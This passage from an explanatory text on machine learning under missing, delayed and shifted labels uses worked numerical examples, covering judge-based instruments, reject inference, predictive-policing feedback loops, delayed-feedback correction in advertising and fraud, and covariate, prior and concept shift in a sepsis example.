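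The 20% rate applies only to the extra defendants whom the lenient judge releases, and only if she would also release everyone the strict judge does. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) examines how even a weaker version of this condition, which has to hold only on average, can fail when judges have different priorities or interpret evidence differently. Applying the 20% to all 100 defendants requires the assumption that the judge's identity affects the release of risky and safe defendants equally. This is true if the file contains everything needed to predict the outcome, or if all judges use their unrecorded impressions in the same additive way. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption often implausible.

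Without it, the data give only a range. Of the lenient judge's 100 defendants, 11 missed court and 20 stayed in jail. If none of the 20 would have missed court, the true rate is 11%, and if all of them would have, it is 31%. The strict judge's cases give a range of 5% to 55%. Because defendants are assigned to judges at random, the true rate must lie within both ranges, so the strict judge's cases do not narrow the range of 11% to 31%. Another judge would narrow it only by releasing people whom the lenient judge detains.

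A range for the true rate can be enough to make a decision. If the court detains only defendants with a risk above 50%, and the whole range for a group is below that, everyone in the group should go free. When the range includes the cut-off, Chen and colleagues choose the prediction with the smallest worst-case error.

They tested both versions on 10,459 home loans with known repayment, after simulating ten loan officers and removing the outcomes of loans that these officers would have refused. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as no correction. The methods that used the officers as an instrument did better, and their advantage grew as the officers relied more on hidden information. The version based on ranges was more accurate than the exact formula even when the formula's condition held, perhaps because a ratio of two estimated covariances is unstable. The instrument was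 valid because the computer assigned the officers at random. It would not be valid at a bank that sends its difficult applications to senior staff.

### What doctors already know about a disease

Medical data may lack random assignment, but outside knowledge is often available. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) models each patient's risk as a combination of recorded features and one unrecorded quantity, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance of being tested rises with this risk and may also depend on other things, such as access to care. Many combinations of values fit such data about equally well, so the paper adds two constraints. It fixes the overall disease rate at a figure from public health statistics, and it assumes that certain features, such as height, affect testing only through the patient's risk.

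The researchers applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a British health database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those women. The researchers constrained the model to an overall rate of 2%. The tested women account for about 1.5 percentage points of that, which leaves about 0.5 points for the other 49%, or a rate of roughly 1% among them. A model without this constraint predicted that the risk of breast cancer rises and then falls with age, which contradicts earlier research. The tested women's records show this pattern because British women rarely have mammograms before 50, and the younger women who do are unusually high-risk.

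To check predictions for untested women, the researchers looked at those who came back for a later visit. Cancer was 2.5 times as common among the fifth with the highest predicted risk as among the fifth with the lowest (4.1% and 1.6%). The model also gave higher values of the unrecorded quantity to women with a family history of breast cancer, even though the researchers had withheld family history from the model. These results are encouraging, although women who return may differ from those who don't. The AUC was only 0.63, similar to that of established risk calculators with comparable inputs.

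The correction depends on the accuracy of its constraints. A national disease rate may not match the rate among the people in a particular database, and doctors may test tall patients more often for reasons nobody has thought of.

### Testing a model when some labels are missing

Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 files, 300 of which have no outcome, and the model classifies 630 of the other 700 correctly. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is 93% if it is right about all 300 and 63% if it is wrong about all of them. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, find ranges like this too wide to be useful. They estimate a probability for each missing label, draw a label at random with that probability, calculate the accuracy, and repeat this many times. This gives a distribution of plausible accuracies.

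Researchers hid 30% of the test labels at random in six datasets. When they estimated accuracy by assigning a probability to each missing label, the average error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 when they ignored the missing cases. The method needs good probabilities, since the error was 7.5 points when they gave every missing label a probability of one half. The method lost some of its advantage when they hid more of one outcome than the other, and ignoring the missing cases then gave better estimates of the true positive rate.

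The method needs probabilities that are calibrated among the people with missing labels. A court can check calibration only among released defendants, and probabilities that are accurate for them can be far off for detained defendants. In the earlier group of 100 defendants with identical files, 14% of those released missed court, but 12 of the 30 whom the judge detained (40%) would have done so. The method is safer when labels are missing by accident or haven't arrived yet.

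### Rejected applicants

Lenders have long tried to estimate how the people they turned down would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. A common form trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label rejected ones, and retrains it on both. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. A lender accepts 600, of whom 10% default, and 25% of the 400 it rejects would have defaulted, so the true rate for all 1,000 is 16%. The model labels the 400 using the 10% rate it learned from the 600. Retraining gives 10% again because those labels add no information about whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

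In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi and colleagues (2024) developed a more careful version of reject inference that labels only selected rejected applications. They conclude that reject inference has modest potential to improve credit models. They found it more promising to correct how lenders evaluate their models, and estimated that using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept would raise a lender's profit by about 8%.

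Some developers mistake a model's agreement with past decisions for evidence that both are right. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia, built on data from approved applicants. The developers used it to score 264 rejected applicants, and it rated none of them low-risk. They took this as a sign that the rejections reflected real credit risk and that lenders could extend the model to new applicants. But nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The model's ratings may match the loan officers' decisions only because both relied on the same signals.

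The only direct way to learn how often rejected applicants would default is to lend to some of them at random. Suppose a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $4,000, so lending is profitable at default rates below 7%. If the lender makes 200 of these random loans and 25% default, it earns $45,000 on the repaid loans and loses $200,000 on the defaults. It loses $155,000 overall and learns the default rate of rejected applicants to within about 6 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many loans and cost $620,000.

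The lender recovers this money only if it discovers good customers among the people it used to reject. If a tenth of them have a true default rate of 4%, the experiment includes about 20 such people, too few to distinguish 4% from an unprofitable 10%. The lender could cut its losses by experimenting only with applicants just below its cut-off, but would then learn nothing about the rest. Borrowers who default are also worse off, and a court that released defendants at random would put other people at risk. (A later section covers random audits, which raise fewer of these problems.)

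### When the model decides whose outcome is observed

Once an organisation acts on a model's predictions, those predictions help determine the data used to train the next model. This data corrects only some of the first model's errors. If a lender's model wrongly rates a group as safe, people in that group get loans, some default, and the next model learns from those defaults. If the model wrongly rates a group as risky, nobody in it gets a loan, so there are no repayments to show that the rating was wrong. Welfare agencies that investigate only the claimants a model flags have the same problem, as a later section describes.

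The loop can also make a good model look bad. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained models on Stanford hospital records to tell doctors when a blood test's result was almost certain, so that they could skip the test. If doctors follow the advice, only the cases that are hard to predict still produce results. In simulations, this made the measured AUC up to 20% too low, and a hospital relying on that figure might withdraw a model that worked.

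Corbin and colleagues suggest withholding some warnings at random. If a hospital withholds 5% of warnings, doctors order those tests as usual, and each result counts 1/0.05 = 20 times. The weights are correct even if doctors know things the record omits, because the hospital itself set the 5%. In the simulations, this method recovered the true performance. Random lending follows the same principle, but withholding a warning costs much less, since the only expense is a blood test that the doctor wanted anyway.

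### Predictive policing

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will occur from records of past crime. Police then patrol those places and add the crimes they find to the records. Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this feedback loop in a simulation in 2016. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) explains it with an urn model from probability theory. The urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. The police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the neighbourhood that matches its colour. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

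Suppose neighbourhoods A and B have equal crime, and a patrol in either finds a crime half the time. Past policing has left 60 balls for A and 40 for B, and there are 100 patrols a month. To follow the averages by hand, we can update the urn once a month:

1. In the first month 60 patrols go to A and find 30 crimes, and 40 go to B and find 20.
2. The urn now holds 90 balls for A and 60 for B, so A again gets 60% of patrols.
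3. The second month adds another 30 and 20, and the urn holds 120 and 80.

The new data seem to confirm the old record every month, and no amount of data will bring A's share down to 50% on average. In a real run, chance would move the share by a few points, and it would not tend to move back.

If the neighbourhoods have different crime rates, the urn exaggerates the difference. Suppose each starts with 50 balls, and a patrol finds a crime half the time in A and a quarter of the time in B. A should get two thirds of the patrols if they are allocated in proportion to crime. It reaches that share within about six months, but it gets about 80% of patrols after two years and about 90% after eight, and its share keeps rising towards 100%. This happens because a patrol in A is twice as likely to add a ball as a patrol in B, and each added ball brings more patrols.

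Ensign and colleagues propose remedies that change only the data fed into the prediction software. In the urn, the police can count a crime found in A with a probability equal to B's current share of patrols, and a crime found in B with a probability equal to A's share. With equal crime and a 60–40 start, they count on average 30 × 0.4 = 12 of the first month's 30 discoveries in A and 20 × 0.6 = 12 of the 20 in B. Both neighbourhoods gain the same number of balls, so A's share of patrols falls to 58% after one month and 52.5% after a year. If A has twice as much crime as B, it gains twice as many balls whatever the current split, so its share settles at two thirds.

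The filter corrects for how often police visit a place, much as weighting corrects for who got a blood test, and it has the same limit. If a force sends every patrol to the place with the highest prediction, it finds no crime elsewhere for the filter to count. The urn model also assumes that patrols don't deter crime and that officers are equally observant everywhere.

The urn leaves out crimes that residents report, which they can do whether or not a patrol is nearby. These reports weaken the loop. Suppose again that A has twice as much crime as B, and that residents report 50 crimes a month in A and 25 in B, in addition to whatever the patrols find. Without any filter, A's share of patrols now settles at about 73%, much closer to the correct 67% than to 100%, but patrols still over-represent A in the record. The filter would remove the remaining error if the police applied it only to the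 crimes they discover themselves. Reports help less with offences such as drug dealing, which rarely have a victim who calls the police, and residents who distrust the police may not report other crimes either.

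## Labels that arrive late

A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, which may be weeks later. A lender learns of a default months after making the loan, and an advertiser may wait days to find out whether a click led to a purchase. Until then, the record usually looks the same as one that will never have a dispute, default or purchase. These outcomes will become known, unlike whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a model trained before then learns from some frauds, defaults and purchases that are labeled as negatives.

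### How delay distorts the recorded rate

Let t be the age of a record. A positive case appears as positive only if it has come to light by then, so

P(recorded positive by age t | x) = P(Y = 1 | x) × F(t | x),

where F is the share of positive cases with inputs x that have shown themselves by age t. Analysts often assume an exponential delay, for which F = 1 − e^(−t/m) and m is the average delay.

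Suppose 10% of a shop's online gift card sales involve a stolen card. Victims report the fraud after 30 days on average if they get phone alerts, and after 60 if they rely on paper statements. The table shows the fraud rates that the bank's files would contain.

| Age of the records | Phone alerts | Paper statements |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| 30 days | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 90 days | 9.5% | 7.8% |
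| 180 days | 10.0% | 9.5% |

A model trained on 15-day-old records learns that paper statements are a sign of safety, although they only delay the report. Even if the true rate among paper customers were 15%, their recorded rate would be 3.3%, still below that of the phone customers. In general, the model treats anything that delays the report of a bad outcome as a sign of a good one. A held-out test on records of the same age has the same error, so the rule will appear correct.

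Time removes only some of the missing positives. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, describes card fraud labels as the end of a sequence in which a bank must authorise the payment, somebody must report it, and the report must mature. Suppose banks authorise 80% of fraudulent payments and victims eventually report 75% of those. However long the bank waits, its files will contain at most 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the fraud attempts. (The section on selective labels covers cases that nobody ever investigates.)

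### Old labels or wrong ones

If developers wait until labels are reliable, the labels may describe a population that no longer exists. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) examined clicks and sales published by the advertising company Criteo. Half of the sales came more than a day after the click, and 13% came more than two weeks after it. An advertiser who waited two weeks would have correct labels for 87% of sales but no training data from the last fortnight. New campaigns accounted for 11.3% of the traffic, and the training data would include nothing from the newest of them.

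How much a label delay matters depends on how fast the population changes. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the time a change takes to complete. At a ratio of 0.25, labels arrive while the old pattern still largely holds. At 1 they describe a mixture of old and new, and at 2 they describe a pattern that no longer exists. If fraudsters replace their methods over 60 days, labels that take 15 days are still useful, but labels that take 120 days describe methods nobody uses any more.

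The best waiting time can lie between these extremes. In a simulation in *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), a longer wait made each label more reliable but left fewer usable records. The model's error above that of the best possible model fell from 0.068 with no wait to almost zero at a wait of 6, then rose again as the sample shrank. If the population also changes during the wait, the best wait will usually be shorter, and a designer won't have an error curve like this one to find it.

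Dropping unresolved cases doesn't solve the problem either. In another simulation from the same paper, positive and negative cases resolved at different speeds. The excess error was still near 0.025 with 6,400 records, whether the analyst dropped the unresolved cases or counted them as negative. For example, six months into a set of one-year loans, some borrowers have defaulted but few have finished repaying, so a file of only the resolved loans consists mostly of defaults.

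Systems that update continuously sometimes record every click as a non-sale immediately, then add a second, positive record if a sale follows. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* lists this as one of the two usual approaches; the other is to wait before labeling the click. If 100 of 1,000 clicks eventually lead to a sale, the training data will contain 1,000 negative and 100 positive records. The model then learns a sale rate of 100/1,100 = 9.1% instead of 10%, and an even lower rate before all the sales have come in.

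### Modelling the delay

Olivier Chapelle proposed a way to use fresh records without taking their labels at face value in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). He fitted two models together, one for the probability p that a click ever leads to a sale and one for the average delay m, both of which depend on the inputs. A click without a sale at age t can mean two things, and its probability is the sum of both:

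(1 − p) + p × e^(−t/m).

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy later. With p = 10%, m = 30 days and t = 15 days, the terms are 0.900 and 0.061, so a click without a sale still has a 6.3% chance of leading to one. At 90 days the chance is about 0.6%. A click without a sale therefore counts as a negative only to the extent that a buyer would probably have bought by now. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that the designer keeps the sales model after training and discards the delay model.

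This removes the downward bias if the assumed curve is right. Yasui and colleagues found that real delays rise and fall in a 24-hour cycle, because people tend to shop at certain hours, and that the pattern differs between campaigns. The method is also less reliable on very recent data. After 15 days, a 10% sales rate with an average delay of 30 days and a 5% rate with an average delay of 10 days both produce about 3.9% recorded sales. Only the timing of those few sales distinguishes the two cases, so the estimates will vary a lot in small samples.

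### Weights from an artificial deadline

Yasui and colleagues avoid assuming a curve by learning from the recent past how many labels were still missing at a given age. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose an artificial deadline some days before today, such as seven, and discard all clicks after it.
2. Look at the remaining clicks that had led to a sale by today. Note which sales had already happened by the deadline.
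3. Train a model on these to predict the chance that a sale has shown up by a given age.
4. Look at the clicks that had no sale at the deadline. Note which of them led to one between the deadline and today.
5. Train a second model on these to predict the chance that a missing sale is really missing and not just late.
6. Return to the full file, including the newest clicks. Weight each recorded sale by 1 divided by the first model's prediction, and each non-sale by the second model's prediction.
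7. Train the sales model on the weighted file.

In a set of 1,000 clicks that are 15 days old, again with a true rate of 10% and an average delay of 30 days, about 39 clicks are labeled as sales and 961 as non-sales. Only 39% of the eventual sales have been recorded, so each recorded sale gets a weight of 2.54, for a weighted total of 100. Of the 961 clicks labeled as non-sales, 900 will never lead to a sale, so each of the 961 gets a weight of 900/961 = 0.94, for a weighted total of 900. The weighted sales rate is therefore 10%, which matches the true rate.

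The correction reduces bias but increases variance. The weight of a sale from a one-day-old click would be about 30, so one lucky sale can noticeably shift the predictions. The correction also assumes that delays haven't changed since the deadline and that every sale has appeared by today. The second assumption is false in the Criteo data with a seven-day deadline, but results were stable for deadlines of one to seven days.

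The researchers trained models on seven overlapping three-week periods and tested each on the following day's clicks, whose outcomes they tracked for 30 days. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.4076 when they ignored the delay, 0.3989 with Chapelle's method and 0.3928 with theirs. The two corrections ranked clicks about equally well, so the new method's gain came from more accurate probabilities, which companies use to calculate their advertising bids. Training with the new method took about 2 hours in total, compared with 140 for Chapelle's.

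In a two-week live test on about one million ad displays, the corrected model brought in 31% more sales than the uncorrected one and spent 28% more. The cost per sale fell by 2%, which could be chance. The uncorrected model had undervalued clicks and bid too little for them, so most of the benefit came from buying more ads rather than choosing better ones. The test covered one campaign, which advertisers tracked for seven days after each click. In earlier offline tests on three campaigns, the correction clearly helped only this one. The other two had tracking periods of one and three days, which left less time for delayed sales.

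### Correcting individual labels

Giving recorded sales extra weight can't make up for a kind of sale that is missing from the training data. For example, a campaign for expensive furniture that started yesterday may have clicks but no sales yet. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore changes the labels. A helper model estimates w, the probability that a click with no sale yet will still lead to one. Training treats that click as a fraction w of a sale and a fraction 1 − w of a non-sale.

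In the example of 1,000 clicks, w is 6.3%. The 961 non-sales contribute 961 × 0.063 ≈ 61 sales, which makes 100 with the 39 on file. Wang and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the loss with the true labels on average if w is right. They train the helper model with an artificial deadline, as Yasui and colleagues did, and report better results than earlier methods on public and private data.

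For the furniture campaign, the helper model still has to estimate w from other campaigns. If furniture buyers take longer to decide than those in its training data, the estimate will be too low. The method therefore replaces a guaranteed error with one that may be smaller or larger, depending on how alike the campaigns are. The helper model's labels are also delayed, because sales that have not happened by today count as negatives in its training data. Wang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

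### Early signs as substitute labels

Sometimes earlier events reveal an outcome before it is officially recorded. Meta uses models to predict which users will fail to pay for services. The true labels arrive weeks or months later, but the behaviour that precedes nonpayment changes quickly. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) used signals that appear soon after a transaction to generate provisional labels. On live traffic, this produced a statistically significant increase in revenue net of losses from nonpayment.

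They describe the method as trading bias for variance. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of users failed to pay three months ago and 6% do now. A model trained on the old, accurate labels is wrong by 2 percentage points, however many records it has. If provisional labels are noisy but right on average, and estimates based on them typically miss by 1 point, the expected squared error of those estimates is 1, compared with 4 for the model trained on old labels.

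A provisional label is a proxy label, however, and may not be right on average. Users who intend to cheat may learn to pay their first small bill, and a model that relies on early payments would then rate them as safe. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) simulates an extreme case in which a short-term measure is used to judge a change to a product. The change had an effect of −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09 on the final outcome through the short-term measure, and a separate effect of 0.5. The true effect was therefore 0.41, but the estimate from the short-term measure was −0.09, so a company relying on it would have rejected a change that worked.

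### Fast and slow labels in card fraud

Banks get some labels for card fraud much later than others. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which a model flags the most suspicious payments each day, and investigators phone the cardholders and label those payments at once. The other payments stay unlabelled until a customer disputes them. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the bank counts it as genuine.

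The quick labels cover only payments that the model flagged as suspicious, and the slow labels, which cover every payment, may be out of date. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of label and averaged the two scores. They tested this by replaying more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the slow labels took a week to arrive. The table shows daily averages for 2014–15.

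| Training labels | Fraudulent cards among 100 checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Slow labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Both kinds, one classifier | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both kinds, two classifiers | 37 | 0.94 |
| All labels from the past week, with no delay | 30 | 0.96 |

Pooling the investigators' labels with those that arrived late barely helped the investigators, because the late labels vastly outnumbered theirs. A separate classifier trained on the investigators' labels contributed half of each score. In the 2013 data, the two classifiers together found 35 fraudulent cards per 100, compared with 22 for the pooled classifier.

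The last row describes an ideal that no bank could achieve, yet its model led to fewer detected frauds than the two classifiers. Most of the model's training data were ordinary payments that nobody would suspect. These helped it rank payments as a whole, which explains the high AUC, but investigators see only the top of the list. The quick labels come from the kind of payment that ends up there.

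This also explains why the usual correction for selection failed. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues gave more weight to the labelled payments that investigators were least likely to check, and the classifier trained on investigators' labels then found 26 fraudulent cards per 100 instead of 32. The weights reduced the influence of the riskiest payments, which were the most informative ones for this task. (The weighted version also used a different type of decision tree, which may account for some of the drop.)

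To test how the system copes with change, the researchers joined payments from non-consecutive months. After the join, the share of fraudulent cards among those checked fell by 7.7% with the two classifiers and by 12.5% with slow labels alone. All these figures depend on the bank's final records, in which a fraud that neither the investigators nor the cardholder noticed counts as a genuine payment.

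### Predicting errors before the labels arrive

Late labels also delay the discovery that a model has stopped working. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Checks on the inputs gave no reliable warning. An alarm based on labels went off soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, several steps later when they took a week, and not at all during the simulation when they took a year.

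PRODEM, a system from the payment company Mastercard, tries to fill this gap by predicting the errors themselves. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, built it in these steps:

1. Train a fraud model on the first two months of data.
2. Let it score the third month, and use that month's labels to find its errors.
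3. Train a larger neural network on the third month to imitate the fraud model's scores and predict where it errs.
4. Run both on new data. If the fraud model flags a payment and the network expects an error, count a false positive. If the fraud model lets a payment through and the network expects an error, count a missed fraud.
5. Raise an alarm if estimated false positives, or their ratio to correctly flagged frauds, exceed the baseline by 25%, or if the estimated share of fraud value caught falls 25% below it.

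The researchers tested this over six more months on two datasets, one with over 3 million card payments a month and one with about 5 million accounts. On the payments, 66% of the network's predicted errors were real, and it found 64% of all errors. The best simple alternative, which treats the fraud model's own uncertainty as a sign of error, scored 51% and 48%. PRODEM raised its alarm in month 4 on both datasets, and the earliest alternative did so in month 5. The table compares PRODEM's estimates with the results measured once the labels arrived.

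| Change from month 1 to month 6 | Actual | Estimated by PRODEM |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, payments | +201% | +170% |
| False positives, accounts | +173% | +144% |
| Share of fraud value caught, payments | −56% | −34% |
| Share of fraud value caught, accounts | −32% | −51% |

PRODEM got every direction right and tracked false positives fairly well. Its estimates of the fraud value caught were much rougher, too high on one dataset and too low on the other. The published formula for this measure also divides by the total value of real fraud, which a bank cannot know until the labels arrive, and the paper does not explain what to use instead.

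The test may also make the method look faster than it would be in practice. It starts right after the third month, as if that month's labels were already complete, although Sethi and colleagues put the usual delay at one to six months. A bank would have to start later or train the network on incomplete labels. Because both models deteriorated, the results also don't show how often PRODEM would raise an alarm about a model that was still working.

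Nobody outside the company can easily settle these questions, because both datasets are private. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) makes this criticism and adds that monthly estimates are too coarse for decisions that banks make daily or weekly, and that PRODEM has no stated margin of error. The network has also learned only the kinds of mistakes the fraud model made in month 3. If fraudsters find a method whose payments look like ordinary shopping (a concept shift, which the next section explains), the network's inputs will not show that the fraud model has begun to miss these payments.

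## When the people scored differ from the people in the training data

Labels that are correct, complete and on time still describe only the training population. If the deployment population differs from it, the effect depends on what exactly has changed. The joint distribution P(X, Y) is the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome, and we can split it in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

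*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for analysing such changes, defines three kinds of shift according to which part changes and which stays the same. A hypothetical hospital that predicts sepsis from whether a patient has a fever can illustrate all three.

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. The hospital cancels planned operations, so the share of its patients with a fever rises from 20% to 60%, but a patient with a fever is as likely to have sepsis as before.

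In *prior shift*, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, sepsis may become more common as an infection spreads through the wards, while 80% of patients with sepsis and 13% of those without it still have a fever.

In *concept shift*, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. For example, if the hospital starts giving antibiotics to everyone who arrives with a fever, far fewer of them develop sepsis.

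The table gives the numbers for 1,000 patients.

| | Patients with a fever | Sepsis among them | Sepsis among the others | Sepsis overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200 | 80 (40%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 600 | 240 (40%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 25% |
| Prior shift | 300 | 200 (67%) | 50 of 700 (7%) | 25% |
| Concept shift | 200 | 20 (10%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 4% |

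A model fitted to the training data predicts 40% for a fever in every row. This is right under covariate shift, too low under prior shift and four times too high under concept shift. Covariate shift and prior shift both raise the overall rate to 25%, so a hospital that knows only its new sepsis rate can't tell whether the 40% still holds. Real changes often combine several kinds. (A later section covers tests for shift.)

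### Weighting for a different mix of patients

Covariate shift changes how many patients get each prediction, which can make an old test result misleading even if each prediction is as reliable as before. Suppose the hospital's full model, which has many more inputs, misclassifies 20% of patients with a fever and 2% of the others. In the held-out files, 20% of patients have a fever, so the error rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. In the new mix of patients, 60% have a fever, and the error rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%.

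The hospital can calculate the second figure from its old files. The average loss in deployment is a sum over all combinations of inputs x and outcome y:

Σ P_deployment(x) × P(y | x) × loss(x, y).

P(y | x) is the same in both populations, so it needs no subscript. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_training(x) gives

Σ P_training(x) × P(y | x) × w(x) × loss(x, y), where w(x) = P_deployment(x) / P_training(x).

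This is an average over the training population in which each case counts w(x) times. Statisticians call the method importance weighting. In the example, a file with a fever gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and any other file gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Among 1,000 held-out files, the model is wrong about 40 patients with a fever and 16 without. The weighted total is 40 × 3 + 16 × 0.5 = 128 errors, or 12.8%. The weights depend only on the inputs, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for new outcomes.

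Weights can also improve training, but only if the model is too simple to fit every kind of patient. A model that had to give everyone the same number would predict 10% without weights and 25% with them. Given enough data, a model that can fit patients with and without a fever separately will predict 40% and 2.5% either way.

Weighting reduces precision because a few files have large weights. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which for these 1,000 files is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500.

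The method fails if the training data contain nobody like the new patients, just as weighting failed for defendants whom judges never release. If the hospital opens a children's ward and all its files come from adults, it has no child's file to weight. The method works little better with very few files. If two of the 1,000 files come from children, and children will make up 20% of patients, each child's file gets a weight of 0.2/0.002 = 100. With only two such files, the estimated rate of sepsis among children can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

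### Correcting for a different base rate

Prior shift makes the predictions themselves wrong, but a simple formula can correct them. By Bayes' rule, the odds of sepsis for a patient with inputs x are

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)].

The first bracket compares how common these inputs are among patients with and without sepsis, which prior shift leaves unchanged. Only the second bracket changes, so

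new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

When the base rate rises from 10% to 25%, its odds rise from 1/9 to 1/3, so the hospital should multiply the odds of every prediction by 3. A prediction of 40% has odds of 2/3, which become 2, or 67%. A prediction of 2.5% has odds of 1/39, which become 1/13, or 7%. Both results match the table.

This correction doesn't change the order of the predictions. The AUC doesn't change either, because it measures how often the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, and the patients in each group look the same as before. A hospital that tracked only the AUC wouldn't notice that the model was underestimating everyone's risk.

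To use the formula, the hospital needs the new base rate before it has new labels. It can estimate this from the share of patients with a fever, which under prior shift equals 0.8π + 0.133(1 − π), where π is the new base rate. If 30% of patients have a fever, π is 25%. This method works only if the change is a prior shift. After the covariate shift in the table, 60% of patients have a fever, and the same calculation gives a sepsis rate of 70%, although the true rate is 25%.

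### Why reweighting cannot fix concept shift

After the concept shift, 10% of patients with a fever develop sepsis. The old files contain 200 patients with a fever, 80 of whom developed sepsis. Importance weights depend only on the inputs, so all 200 get the same weight, and their sepsis rate stays at 40%.

The base-rate correction doesn't help either, even if the hospital knows that its overall rate has fallen to 4%. It would reduce the 40% to 20%, which is still twice the true risk, and it would reduce the correct 2.5% to about 1%. The hospital could reach 10% by counting each of the 80 patients with sepsis as one sixth of a patient, but it would need to know the true risk already to choose that fraction. The hospital needs outcomes from patients treated under the new policy, or outside knowledge of how well the antibiotics work.

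### Is under-representation the main problem?

When a model works badly for a group, people often blame a shortage of that group in the training data. This explanation comes in large part from research on images, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial software that classifies faces by gender. The software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But the study tested finished software and didn't vary the training data, so it can't show how much of the gap came from having too few darker-skinned women in that data.

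Ceccon and colleagues did vary the training data. Their datasets covered income, employment, reoffending, violent crime in communities, credit risk, chest X-rays and skin conditions. They split the income data once by sex and once by marital status, which made eight comparisons. They either removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed the same shares of that group's positive labels to negative. They repeated each experiment ten times and tested the models on unaltered records. The first section gave some of their results for X-rays, income by sex and credit. The table shows the gap between the two groups' true positive rates in four other comparisons.

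| Outcome and groups | Unaltered data | Group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, married and unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Community crime, by ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, X-rays and income by sex. It significantly narrowed the gap in the comparison by marital status. Flipping all the positive labels significantly widened the gap in six of the eight.

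The two exceptions were employment and reoffending. As the first section explained, flipped labels widen the gap less when the inputs reveal little about a person's group. The inputs predicted the group with an AUC below 0.7 in these two datasets, compared with above 0.9 in the four comparisons with the largest gaps. When the researchers deleted the income dataset's inputs one by one, starting with the one most closely tied to sex, flipped labels did less and less damage.

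The definition of covariate shift suggests why removing a group often did little harm. If education and hours of work predict income in the same way for married and unmarried people, a model trained on one group also works for the other.

Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether it was better to include a group with 20% of its positive labels flipped or to leave it out. Leaving it out produced the smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but the difference was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status (0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06). The experiment shows that including a group with biased labels can produce a larger gap than leaving it out, but it doesn't establish that this usually happens.

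Their wider conclusion, that researchers have overemphasised under-representation, needs some caution because the unaltered datasets already under-represented some groups. Only 14% of the people in the skin images had dark skin, so removing them compares having a few such images with having none, and doesn't show the effect of adding many more. Women were nearly half of the X-ray patients, and removing them did widen the gap. The severity of the two treatments is also hard to compare, since few real datasets mislabel every positive case in a group.

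The knee X-ray study from an earlier section is further evidence that missing groups can matter, because networks trained on diverse patients accounted for more of the racial gap in pain than one trained without Black patients. A missing group matters most if its inputs relate to the outcome differently. Suppose that older people often develop sepsis without a fever. A model trained only on younger patients would then reassure doctors about exactly the older patients who need attention, and no correct label in its files would reveal the mistake. (Amsterdam tried to correct its training sample for a welfare fraud model, as a later section describes.)

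### The Epic sepsis model

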